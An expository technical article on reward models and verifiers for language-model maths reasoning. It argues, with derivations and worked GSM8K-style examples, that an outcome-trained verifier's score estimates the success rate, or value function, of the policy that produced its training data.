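# Reading a learned verifier's score as the value function of the policy that generated its training data

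## Verifiers, policies and value functions

A verifier is a model that scores solutions written by a language model, usually to problems in mathematics or programming. Developers use the scores to choose among finished attempts, to steer unfinished ones, and sometimes as a reward in further training. Many verifiers learn from data that needs no human judgement. A language model writes many solutions to problems with known answers, a program checks each final answer, and every part of a solution gets the same label as its final answer. The trained verifier can then score any part of a solution, including an opening line that nobody has marked right or wrong.

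A learned verifier's score can be read as an estimate of how often the model that wrote the training solutions would reach the right answer from a given point in a solution. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents acting for reward, this quantity is called the value function of a policy. This reading matters in practice because people often apply a verifier to a different model from the one that supplied its training data.

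### Solving a problem as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. On a maths problem it normally writes out some working before the answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school problems. In one of them, Beth bakes "4, 2 dozen batches" of cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? A good solution has three lines: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, 96 / 16 = 6 each.

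Researchers describe this as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for moving between states, and rewards. The state is the question plus the text so far. The action is the next step. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) gives the transition rule as plain concatenation, $s_{t+1} = [s_t, a_t]$: the new state is the old text with the new step stuck on the end. Such a transition is deterministic. In a board game the opponent replies, and a robot's wheel may slip, but the same step after the same text always produces the same longer text. All the chance lies in the model's choice of steps. (A model that queries a live search engine breaks this assumption, since the results can vary.)

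The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, and intermediate steps get no reward. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) also considers only processes where the reward depends on the outcome alone. A correct answer usually matches the reference, but some references are wrong. In another of the GSM8K examples, six party guests drink 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 sodas out of 36. That leaves 14, but the reference solution counts an extra 3 sodas and gets 11, so a model that solves the problem correctly gets a reward of 0. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of their problems contain errors this serious.

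The amount of text that counts as one action is chosen for convenience. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats each token as an action, with a special end token that closes the episode. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) treats each line as an action. Training on human preferences commonly treats the whole response as a single action (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), but that leaves no partial solutions to score.

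### Policy, value and advantage

A policy, written $\pi$, assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each possible next step $a$ from each state $s$. A language model's policy depends on the prompt, the length limit and the temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less frequent) as well as the network, so one network at two temperatures is two policies. Tools are also part of the policy, such as the calculator that Cobbe and colleagues used to overwrite their models' arithmetic at test time.

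Any verifier involves two policies: the generating policy, which wrote the solutions in the verifier's training data, and the deployed policy, which writes the partial solutions the verifier scores in use. The two can be the same, as they were in the original GSM8K experiments.

A partial solution, or prefix, is a state $s$ in the sense above: the question plus the steps so far. A rollout from $s$ is one completion of it, in which $\pi$ carries on until it stops. The value of $s$ under $\pi$ is the average reward of such rollouts:

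$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R(s, y)\big] = \Pr(\pi \text{ finishes correctly from } s),$$

where $y$ is the completion and $R$ the reward. The second equality holds because the reward is always 0 or 1.

Many papers, Setlur and colleagues' among them, work with $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected reward once $\pi$ has taken step $a$ from $s$. Since the transition is deterministic and no intermediate step earns anything, $Q^\pi(s,a) = V^\pi([s,a])$. Scoring a step and scoring the prefix that ends with it come to the same thing. The value before a step is then the average of the values after it, weighted by how often the policy takes each step:

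$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, V^\pi([s,a]).$$

The advantage of a step is the change it makes to the value:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = V^\pi([s,a]) - V^\pi(s).$$

Suppose a small model opens half of its attempts at the cookie question with "8 dozen" and finishes 90 percent of those correctly. In the other half, it misreads "4, 2 dozen" as 42 dozen and finishes only 10 percent of those correctly. The model is right half the time overall, so the question on its own has value 0.5, the good opening has an advantage of +0.4 and the bad one −0.4. Weighted by how often the model takes each step, the advantages average to zero, as they do for any policy measured against itself, because $V^\pi(s)$ is already the weighted average over $\pi$'s possible next steps.

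If a stronger model that rereads the question before answering continues from the "42 dozen" prefix and recovers 7 times in 10, the prefix's value rises from 0.1 to 0.7, although its text is unchanged. The value of a partial solution depends on the policy that completes it, so the definition of $V^\pi$ needs the superscript to identify that policy.

The optimal value, $V^*(s) = \max_\pi V^\pi(s)$, is also the value function of a policy, the best possible one. It is uninformative for written solutions because transitions are deterministic, so $V^*(s) = 1$ whenever any text within the length limit leads from $s$ to the reference answer. For example, a solution that has reached "42 dozen" can continue with "No, that should be 8 dozen" and go on to the reference answer, 6. Unless space is about to run out, nearly every prefix therefore has an optimal value of 1, however bad it is.

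Go programmers met the same distinction earlier. In their 2016 paper on the program AlphaGo, David Silver and colleagues described a "value network" that looks at a board position and predicts the winner. They had one policy network play itself, collected 30 million positions, each from a different game, and paired each position $s$ with the eventual result $z$, which was +1 or −1. Then they fitted the value network $V_\theta$ by minimising the squared error

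$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\theta(s) - z)^2\big].$$

Silver and colleagues said that they ideally wanted the value under perfect play, but estimated the value when their strongest policy played both sides.

### Training a verifier on outcomes

The counterpart for language models is the outcome reward model, or ORM, a verifier trained only on whether the final answer was correct. Lambert traces the idea to Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, though the term came later, in 2022. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models, mostly with 6 billion or 175 billion parameters, on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems to produce the generator. They stopped after two passes because further training made the generator's samples too similar. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from the generator at temperature 0.7 and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, which gave about 750,000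 labelled solutions. A second network, the verifier, made one pass over these solutions and learned to predict the labels.

The verifier is itself a language model with a small extra output that yields a number after every token. In training, each of these numbers has the same target, the label of the whole solution. Lambert writes the usual loss for a solution of $T$ tokens with label $r$ as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(r \log p_\theta(s_t) + (1-r)\log\big(1-p_\theta(s_t)\big)\Big)\right],$$

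where $p_\theta(s_t)$ is the verifier's probability after $t$ tokens. (Cobbe and colleagues used squared error, as in AlphaGo, and found that the choice made a negligible difference.) The label $r$ carries no index $t$. If a solution goes wrong only in its last line, all the sound lines before it get a 0, and if a solution blunders its way to the right answer, the blunders get a 1. For any single line this is a terrible label. Across many solutions that share a prefix, though, the labels average out to a success rate.

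Cobbe and colleagues compared this design with a verifier that made a single prediction at the end of the solution. The per-token version learned more slowly at first, since its task is harder and noisier, but it finished ahead and was still improving late in training, while the whole-solution version soon began to overfit. They noted that one can view the per-token verifier as "a token-level value function", and hypothesised that judging the reasoning throughout keeps a verifier from merely memorising final answers. The evidence for this hypothesis is limited, because the whole-solution verifier reached about the same level as the per-token one when they added dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to guard against memorisation. Much of the gain may therefore have been regularisation, although only the per-token verifier is trained to score a prefix.

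Other results in the paper hint that a verifier is closely tied to its generator. Starting the verifier from the generator's weights worked slightly better than starting from the pretrained model, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that familiarity with the generator's way of writing helps the verifier score its solutions. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They took this as a sign that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics to tell one generator's solutions apart, rather than checking them thoroughly.

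Cobbe and colleagues also printed a few solutions with each token coloured by its score. In one, the score starts well short of certainty and rises as a correct solution unfolds, as an estimated success rate should. They attribute this pattern to the large share of failed solutions in the training data. In another, the solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning and gets a low score. They say that the verifier "correctly assigned a low score", although their own labelling rule would have counted the solution as correct. So even the paper that introduced the method read the score as a judgement of the reasoning.

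A process reward model (PRM) trains on a separate label for each step. When the labels come from a person or a judging model, the PRM's score is meant to indicate whether the step is sound. If the labels instead come from rollouts that start at each step, the score estimates some policy's value.

Lambert distinguishes ORMs from value functions. An ORM learns from a fixed set of labels. Practitioners usually use "value function" to mean a critic, which trains alongside a policy and whose targets change as the policy changes. People do build the two differently, but the difference is mainly whether the policy stays fixed. Lambert also describes an ORM's output after each token as roughly the probability that the final answer is correct given the text so far. That probability is a value once one specifies which policy writes the rest of the text.

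### Best-of-N and beam search

The simplest way to use a verifier is best-of-N: sample N complete solutions from a policy, score them all and return the one with the highest score. With N = 100, Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters that answered once, a gain they equate to a 30-fold increase in size. (This was with the full training set. With too little data the verifier did not help.)

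If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the verifier never errs, best-of-N succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, the chance that at least one attempt is correct. A model that is right 20 percent of the time would reach 89 percent with ten attempts. Actual verifiers do worse, and extra samples can reduce accuracy. The 6-billion-parameter model improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then declined, because a wider search also finds more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Setlur and colleagues treat best-of-N as a policy in its own right. It has different values from the model alone because selection changes how often the final answer is correct.

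Beam search uses the verifier earlier, to score partial solutions. In Setlur and colleagues' description, it keeps a "beam" of at most B partial solutions, which at the start contains only the question. The policy samples C possible next steps from each one, the verifier scores all the resulting prefixes, and the search keeps the best B. With B = C = 4, each round scores 16 candidates and discards 12 once the beam is full. The rounds continue until the solutions are complete. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats beam search and best-of-N as special cases of one algorithm in which the amount of text the policy writes between scorings is adjustable.

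For best-of-N, it mostly doesn't matter which policy's value the verifier estimates, provided that solutions are ranked by the score at the last token. The value of a complete solution is its reward, which is the same under every policy, though the verifier can still misjudge it. Some variants use the minimum or average score over all tokens, which brings the scores of prefixes back in. The choice of policy does matter for beam search, which permanently discards partial solutions based on a forecast of how the rest would go. An outcome-trained verifier learned to make that forecast from how the policy that generated its training data finishes solutions.

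## The score as the success rate of the policy that generated the data

Beam search uses a score to decide which partial solutions to discard. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) wanted a score that could guide this kind of search. They distinguish rewards, which depend on the steps already written, from values, which depend on how the solution will end. They argue that training a verifier only on final outcomes is "secretly" a way of training a value model, and that its score on a partial solution is the probability that the final answer will be correct.

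In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) tie that probability to a particular policy. They say an ORM approximates the value function of the model that wrote its training solutions, and they sometimes write it as $\text{ORM}_\pi$ because what it learns is "heavily dependent on the data generating policy". Yu and colleagues mean much the same thing, but their formula conditions only on the question and the steps so far. The generator comes in only as the source of the samples, so the subscript is a useful addition.

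Mia has 8 cups of flour and spills 2. Each batch of scones takes 3/4 of a cup. How many batches can she make? A solution correctly begins "8 − 2 = 6 cups left", and the only remaining step is to divide 6 by 3/4, which gives 8. Suppose policy A finishes correctly from here only 2 times in 10, because it tends to multiply instead and get 4.5, while policy B finishes correctly 9 times in 10. A verifier trained on A's solutions should then give this opening 0.2, and a verifier trained on B's solutions should give it 0.9. Both scores are correct because each is the success rate of the policy that generated that verifier's training data.

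Havrilla and colleagues wanted to find the first mistake in a solution. The obvious rule was to take the first step at which the score falls to 0.5 or below, but with A's verifier, that rule marks the correct step "8 − 2 = 6" as a mistake. Their own example is a model that almost always fails at division, so its verifier gives a division problem a low score before the model has written any steps. They call such scores overly pessimistic and say that the ORM "hallucinates" errors. The 0.2 from A's verifier is pessimistic as a judgment of the subtraction, but not as a forecast of what A will do.

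### Why outcome training produces a success rate

Fix a prefix $s$, and let $p$ be the probability that a training solution containing $s$ has the label 1. If the verifier outputs $v$ at $s$, its expected squared error there is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-r)^2 \mid s\big] = (v-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term doesn't depend on $v$, so the best output is $v = p$, the average label. For cross-entropy, the expected loss is $-p\log v-(1-p)\log(1-v)$. Its derivative, $(v-p)/\big(v(1-v)\big)$, is negative when $v < p$ and positive when $v > p$, so the best output is again $p$.

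So far this is true of any 0-or-1 label, whether it records exam results or rain. The policy enters through the way the solutions came about. A language model draws each token using only the text so far. Once $s$ is on the page, the rest of a training solution is therefore a draw from $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$, which makes it a rollout from $s$, and the label is that rollout's reward. Hence

$$p = \Pr(r = 1 \mid s) = V^\pi(s).$$

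In the flour example, a score of $v$ has an expected squared error of $(v-0.2)^2 + 0.16$ on A's data. A verifier that outputs 0.2 still has an error of 0.16, because the prefix isn't enough to predict which of A's attempts will succeed. A verifier that outputs 0.9 has an error of 0.65. Training on A's solutions therefore pushes the score of a good opening down to 0.2, even if the network can recognise that the subtraction is right.

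Yu and colleagues prove a version of this for a finite sample. They set the derivative of the total squared error with respect to one prefix's score to zero and find that the score equals the fraction of correct answers among the sampled solutions that contain exactly that prefix. They note that this estimate's precision depends on the sampling.

That remark matters a lot for long prefixes. If a developer samples 100 solutions to the flour question, many may open with the same line, but after a few lines most will have wording that no other sample shares. The average of a single label is 0 or 1, so a network that minimised its training loss perfectly would give most long prefixes the label of the one solution they came from, rather than learn their value. The derivation concerns the expected loss on fresh solutions, and an actual verifier can get near the minimum of that loss only by giving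 similar scores to similar prefixes. This is probably one reason Cobbe and colleagues made a single pass over their verifier data. Yu and colleagues say they did not explore how well a value model generalises.

### What the first experiments support

Yu and colleagues did test whether the scores on prefixes are useful. They used outcome-trained verifiers to guide beam search on GSM8K and on the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In GSM8K, fewer than 35 percent of the solutions that their generator sampled unaided were correct. Under guidance, more than 65 percent of the candidates in the last round were. In the Game of 24 the share rose from about 10 percent to about 80 percent. Guided search also did better than choosing among finished solutions. With 20 candidates and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it reached 69.0 percent on GSM8K against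 65.5 percent, and 78.7 percent on the Game of 24 against 65.3 percent. (With 100 candidates the gaps were much smaller.)

The Game of 24 is more informative than GSM8K. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, a player can win by multiplying all four numbers. The step "4 − 3 = 1" is also correct arithmetic, but it leaves 1, 1 and 2, which cannot make 24. Yu and colleagues labelled steps once for logical correctness alone and once for both correctness and contribution to the right answer. The two sets of labels agreed on 98.6 percent of steps in GSM8K but only 56.9 percent in the Game of 24. There, a verifier trained on correctness alone failed to guide the search, while the outcome-trained verifier eventually matched one trained on both criteria. In GSM8K, where a correct step nearly always helps, training on outcomes and training on logical correctness gave almost identical results (65.8 and 65.9 percent correct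 candidates).

An outcome-trained score therefore carries information about how a solution will end. These experiments can't show whether it reflects the behavior of one particular policy, because a hand of 1, 1 and 2 is hopeless for every policy, and the same generator wrote the training solutions and did the searching. More relevantly, Havrilla and colleagues report that ORMs trained on the solutions of larger models, or on easier tasks, came closer to judging whether steps are correct. This is what we would expect if the score is a value function, since a strong policy seldom fails from a correct prefix.

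### One outcome or an average of several

A label of 0 or 1 is a crude measurement of a value of 0.2. The obvious improvement is to sample $K$ rollouts from the prefix and use the fraction that succeed, known as a soft label. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, work out what this buys. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so the soft label has mean and variance

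$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V\big] = V^\pi(s), \qquad \mathrm{Var}\big[\hat V\big] = \frac{V^\pi(s)\,\big(1-V^\pi(s)\big)}{K}.$$

An ORM's label is the case $K=1$. For A at the flour prefix, the label's standard deviation is 0.4 with one rollout, 0.14 with eight and 0.04 with a hundred. The mean is 0.2 in every case, so all of these labels lead to the same ideal verifier. The number of rollouts affects how much data the network needs to learn that verifier and how much sampling the developer has to do.

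Sun and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimate made from the same $K$ outcomes can have a lower variance. To reduce the variance further, they add outcomes from rollouts that the developer has already run from the next step. These contain information about the current step because the value before a step is the average of the values after it. In a simulation, eight rollouts combined in this way were about as precise as ten ordinary ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder maths problems, the method improved best-of-32 accuracy by 2.2 points over the same kind of verifier without it. The method relies on $\pi$ having chosen the next step, because if B chose that step and A did the rollouts, the average would be neither policy's value.

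In *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) sample complete solutions, as for an ORM, and label each token with the fraction of correct answers among the solutions that are identical up to and including that token. Suppose only one of three solutions is right. The tokens in their common opening get 1/3. One wrong solution then branches off, and the rest of its tokens get 0. The other two continue together with labels of 1/2 until they diverge, after which the wrong one's tokens get 0 and the right one's get 1. This takes no sampling beyond the original solutions, whereas fresh rollouts from every token would need an amount of text that grows with the square of the solution's length.

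Lee and colleagues argue that an ORM learns values only implicitly, and that explicit labels should make the estimates more accurate. They compared both kinds of verifier with approximate true values computed from 256 samples per GSM8K test question. With explicit labels, the root mean squared error fell from 0.2813 to 0.2575 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.2471 to 0.2406 for a version of it fine-tuned on a maths dataset. Beam search accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1 percentage point on GSM8K across four models, and by about 2.5 points on 500 problems from the harder MATH benchmark for both models tested.

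These gains are real but hard to attribute to better targets. If $m$ sampled solutions share a prefix and their labels average $\bar r$, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}(v-r_i)^2 = m\,(v-\bar r)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{m}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

The left side is the loss that an ORM with squared error minimises at that prefix, and the first term on the right is the loss that Lee and colleagues' model minimises. The last term doesn't depend on $v$, so the two methods have identical gradients over the full training set. Averaging the labels makes individual batches less noisy, which may well help a network that trains only briefly, but it adds no information about value.

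One of the paper's own results suggests the same thing. With best-of-256 on GSM8K, Mistral 7B improved from 85.52 to 88.17 percent, a larger gain than in beam search. At the last token of a finished solution, the label is simply whether the answer was right, so there is nothing left to average. The "true values" behind the error figures also have the weakness noted above for long prefixes. After a test solution has diverged from the other 255, its "true value" is just its own outcome, so even a perfect verifier would show a substantial error. The figures can be used to compare two verifiers, but 0.25 is not the typical distance between a score and $V^\pi$.

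### What shifts the target

The derivation assumed an unselected sample of solutions from one policy and a loss that is minimized by predicting the average label. Developers regularly break each of these assumptions, often for good reasons.

Take class balancing. When a policy fails most of the time, its data consist mostly of 0s, and a developer may count each correct solution $w$ times to even things up. The best output at a prefix is then the weighted share of correct solutions:

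$$\frac{w\,V}{w\,V + 1 - V}.$$

With $w=4$, A's value of 0.2 becomes 0.5 and B's 0.9 becomes 0.97. Throwing away three quarters of the wrong solutions has the same effect. The formula increases with $V$, so a single weight for the whole dataset distorts the probabilities but not the ranking of prefixes. Anyone who knows $w$ can recover the value from an output $u$ as $u/\big(u + w(1-u)\big)$. Balancing each question separately is worse, because a question that the policy gets right 10 percent of the time and one it gets right 90 percent of the time would both start at 0.5, and the scores would no longer show which is harder for the policy.

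Removing duplicate solutions also changes the weights, by an amount nobody chose. If A makes ten attempts from the flour prefix, and the two correct ones are identical while the eight failures all differ, deduplication leaves one correct solution out of nine. The target drops from 0.2 to about 0.11.

Mixing data from several policies has a subtler effect. Let $c_i$ be the number of solutions sampled from policy $i$ for a question, and $\Pr_i(s)$ the probability that this policy writes the prefix $s$. The ideal score is

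$$V_{\text{mix}}(s) = \frac{\sum_i c_i \Pr_i(s)\, V^{\pi_i}(s)}{\sum_i c_i \Pr_i(s)}.$$

The score weights each policy's value by the probability that the policy wrote the prefix. If the data contains equal numbers of solutions from A and B, and both are equally likely to write the flour prefix, the score is 0.55. If B is four times as likely as A to write it, the score rises to 0.76. Wording can therefore affect the score even when the mathematics is the same. If B usually writes "Remaining flour: 6 cups" and A usually writes "8 − 2 = 6", the first phrasing should get a higher score because it suggests that B wrote the solution.

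The mixture is still the value function of a policy, one that picks A or B at random at the start, in proportion to their shares of the data, and uses that choice to the end. But nobody deploys that policy, so its success rate is an odd thing to estimate. Developers can create mixtures without realizing it, for example by pooling samples from two temperatures or from successive checkpoints of one model. Length limits also matter. Havrilla and colleagues cut off rollouts after 300 tokens when they made labels for a related verifier, so a prefix from which their model would have needed 400 tokens to finish counted as a failure.

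Changing the loss can remove the probability altogether. Reward models for human preferences usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred ($y^w$) and one rejected ($y^l$), with the Bradley–Terry loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the model's score and $\sigma$ is the function that turns a real number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores appears. Adding 5 to both changes nothing, so the loss never settles what a score of 2 means for one response on its own. Developers could form such pairs from correct and incorrect maths solutions, and the resulting scores could rank them well without being success rates.

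The usual version of this loss also applies only to the last token, so the scores on prefixes are not trained. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) shows the effect of this. Given the first half of each of two responses, standard preference models identified the better response between 48 and 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

Nikulkov's remedy, called Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, keeps the pairwise loss and adds two squared-error terms. The first pulls the score at each token towards the model's score at the end of the response, and the second pulls it towards the score at the next token. Nikulkov proves that the first term is minimized when each score equals the expected final score given the text so far, and that the second gives the same result by induction backwards from the end. Accuracy on half-responses rose to between 58 and 89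 percent, with the best results from the larger models, and accuracy on complete responses hardly changed.

This restores a value function, but it is the expected value of the model's own final score. That score's zero point is still arbitrary, so the value isn't a probability of success. The expectation also holds only approximately. If it were exact, later changes in the score would be uncorrelated with the current score, but Nikulkov found a positive correlation. The size of the error is unclear because Nikulkov tested preferred and rejected responses separately, and sorting responses by outcome can itself produce a correlation. Nikulkov also states explicitly that the expectation depends on the policy, since it is taken over future tokens and changes with the model that writes them.

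### Finished solutions

Once the flour solution ends with "6 ÷ 3/4 = 8 batches", its ideal score is 1 whether A or B wrote it. Yu and colleagues treat the same trained model's score as a reward once the final answer is visible and as a value before that. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines an ORM as a model that evaluates the whole response, so its definition doesn't cover scores on prefixes.

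In practice the generating policy still affects the scores of finished solutions, because a verifier can't always tell whether the answer is right. Write $\phi(s)$ for whatever the network manages to extract from the text. The best it can output is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R \mid \phi(s)\big],$$

the success rate, in its training data, of solutions that look the same to it. Suppose the verifier cannot divide by a fraction either. All it can extract from the finished flour solution is that someone has attempted such a division. If it learned from A's solutions, the best score is 0.2, although the solution is correct. If it learned from B's, the best score is 0.9.

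Partial checking reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. By Bayes' rule, detecting a feature that is four times as common in correct solutions as in wrong ones multiplies the odds of correctness by four. A's odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, a score of 0.5, and B's go from 9:1 to 36:1, a score of 0.97. (The arithmetic is the same as for class balancing with $w=4$.) The base rate stops affecting the score only when the check is conclusive. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifiers relied on fairly coarse heuristics, and the score of such a verifier depends heavily on the base rate.

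This can affect best-of-N, which otherwise depends little on the generating policy. Suppose one candidate divides 6 by 3/4, and another adds up 3/4 of a cup at a time until the flour runs out. Both get 8. A verifier trained on A's solutions, where division often goes wrong, may well give the second candidate the higher score. This doesn't matter when both are right. But if the second candidate miscounts and gets 7, the correct answer may score lower because A often got division wrong, even if B wrote both candidates and almost never gets a division wrong.

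### Verifiers and critics

Based on Lambert's distinction between ORMs and critics, one could object that calling an ORM a value function blurs two different training procedures. An ORM is trained on fixed labels, while a critic's targets often depend partly on its own predictions at later tokens.

Regression on final outcomes (the Monte Carlo method) and regression on the next prediction (the temporal-difference method) are different ways to learn the same value function for a fixed policy. Nikulkov points out that the two extra terms in Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling have these two forms, and the proofs show that both terms have the same minimum. The choice between them affects how noisy the targets are and how errors spread from one token to another, but not which function an ideal learner would end up with. The name also has a precedent in AlphaGo's value network, which learned from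 a fixed collection of finished games.

Lambert's distinction matters when the policy changes. Suppose A is trained further and now finishes the flour problem correctly 9 times in 10. The score from a critic trained alongside A would rise from 0.2 to 0.9, while the ORM's score would stay at 0.2. The ORM's score would still be the value of the earlier policy, which the developer has replaced.

To test how much this matters, Nikulkov replaced the critic in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, with the temporally coherent reward model. PPO normally updates its critic throughout training, but Nikulkov kept the replacement frozen. The trained policies did about as well as usual when a separate reward model scored them, while peak memory use fell by 27 percent and the time per training step by 19 percent. The frozen model also had a head start, because an ordinary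 critic in this set-up needed 20 to 30 steps to become accurate.

This result does not show that an out-of-date value function is as good as a current one. The policy trained with the frozen model moved less far from its starting point than in the ordinary run (26 percent less, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions), so the frozen values had less chance to become outdated. More importantly, these runs used a PPO setting that computes advantages from the full final reward and uses the critic only as a baseline to subtract. An inaccurate baseline makes the updates noisier but leaves their average direction unchanged, so a critic with quite wrong values could have passed the same test.

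## The score as a judgement of whether the steps are correct

The step "8 − 2 = 6" is correct whichever policy finishes the flour problem. Many researchers conclude that a score on a partial solution should depend only on what the solution contains. On this view, a score of 0.2 for that step is wrong, however often the generating policy goes on to fail. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the case most firmly in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, where they call step correctness "an intrinsic property of the reasoning trajectory" and describe any part of a rollout-based label that varies with the policy as noise. The position is intuitive, because people mostly want a verifier to find where a solution went wrong, and a teacher doesn't take marks off the first line of a pupil's homework because the pupil is bad at fractions.

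### Human step labels and outcome-trained scores

An ORM can come fairly close to judging whether steps are correct without any step labels in its training data. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained an ORM and a PRM on GSM8K solutions. For the PRM, human annotators compared each solution with the reference and marked the first major mistake, if any. All steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. On a validation set of 162 solutions with 913 steps, the ORM's predictions agreed with these human labels 85 percent of the time, but with the outcome labels, the kind it was trained to predict, only 77 percent of the time.

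Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network learns to recognise correct steps because this is easier than working out the final answer internally, but a pure value function could produce the same pattern. Suppose a policy finishes correctly 80 percent of the time from any correct prefix and never from an incorrect one. The ideal outcome-trained score is then 0.8 at correct prefixes and 0 at incorrect ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, this score matches the human label at every step but the outcome at only 80 percent of correct prefixes, because a correct prefix does not determine whether the attempt will go wrong later.

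This explanation is probably incomplete. The annotated problems were apparently only those on which the policy's most common answer was wrong, and on such problems an exact value function would score many correct steps below 0.5. At the last step nothing remains to forecast, so the two kinds of label differ there only when the answer is right and the working is wrong. In one such solution, Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", but the answer of 12 masks in two days is right. The ORM agreed more with the human labels at the last step too, so it must have given low scores to a fair number of solutions with right answers.

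If the score is read as a value, a low score for a finished solution with the right answer is a mistake. The verifier probably makes this mistake because it relies on the coarse cues discussed earlier, and in maths word problems bad working rarely leads to the right answer. Judging the steps and judging the answer therefore give nearly the same result in these problems, but Uesato and colleagues caution that this may not hold in other domains.

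### The optimal value as a bridge

Havrilla and colleagues connect the two views through $V^*$, which in their account is 1 for a prefix with no mistakes and 0 for a prefix with a mistake that will make the final answer wrong. Correctness is then the value function of a policy that always reaches the right answer from a prefix with no mistakes, and $V^\pi$ should approach it as $\pi$ gets stronger.

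But $V^*$ as defined earlier is 1 for nearly every prefix, since the best policy can go back and correct a mistake. Their account needs to require that the policy build on the steps already written. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators the same restriction, defining a major mistake as a step that stated something incorrect, or one after which nobody could reach the solution "without undoing that step".

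Let $V^\pi_{\text{keep}}(s)$ be the probability that $\pi$ finishes correctly from $s$ without retracting any of it. Then

$$V^\pi(s) = V^\pi_{\text{keep}}(s) + \Pr(\pi \text{ retracts part of } s \text{ and finishes correctly}).$$

For a prefix with a fatal error, the first term is close to 0 under any policy. For a sound prefix, it rises towards 1 as the policy improves, so in this sense the value approaches correctness. Even the best possible $V_{\text{keep}}$ isn't quite a measure of correctness, because a step such as "4 − 3 = 1" in the Game of 24 is true but can make 24 unreachable. The second term also grows with the policy's ability, but only when the prefix contains an error. A stronger policy's values therefore produce fewer false alarms about sound steps but are higher for mistakes that the policy can repair.

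Which effect is stronger depends on the models. Havrilla and colleagues used Llama 2 models fine-tuned on short solutions, which probably rarely revised a step, and found that stronger policies helped. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven newer Qwen models with the human step labels in PRM800K, a large collection of solutions, and found that greater ability didn't bring the models' labels closer to the human ones. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.698 when a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters did the rollouts and 0.549 when a general model with 32 billion did them. Accuracy was 65.5 and 63.1 percent respectively.

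### What a hard label estimates

Havrilla and colleagues wanted a verifier that directly approximates $V^*$, the value function of a perfect policy. They had no such policy to sample from, so they sampled eight rollouts of their own policy from each step. They labelled the step positive if at least one rollout reached the right answer, because one success shows that a successful continuation exists. They call a verifier trained on these labels a stepwise ORM, or SORM.

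If each rollout succeeds with probability $V^\pi(s)$, all $K$ of them fail with probability $(1-V^\pi(s))^K$. The hard label therefore has the mean

$$\Pr(\text{label}=1 \mid s) = 1-\big(1-V^\pi(s)\big)^K,$$

and this is what an ideal verifier trained on hard labels would output.

| Rollouts | $V^\pi = 0.01$ | $V^\pi = 0.05$ | $V^\pi = 0.2$ | $V^\pi = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
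| K = 8 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.996 |
| K = 64 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With eight rollouts, a prefix with a value of 0.2 gets a positive label 83 percent of the time. The flour prefix that looked bad under policy A would now look fine. But the new number is still a policy's value: the success rate of best-of-K from that prefix, with a perfect checker that picks a correct completion whenever there is one.

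The formula always increases with $V^\pi$, so ideal hard-label scores rank prefixes exactly as the original values do. If a sound prefix and a flawed one both have value 0.1, they get the same score at every $K$. More rollouts make a positive label more likely for a sound step that the policy rarely finishes from, but also for a mistake that it rarely repairs. A mistake that the policy repairs one time in ten gets a positive label 57 percent of the time with 8 rollouts and 99.9 percent with 64.

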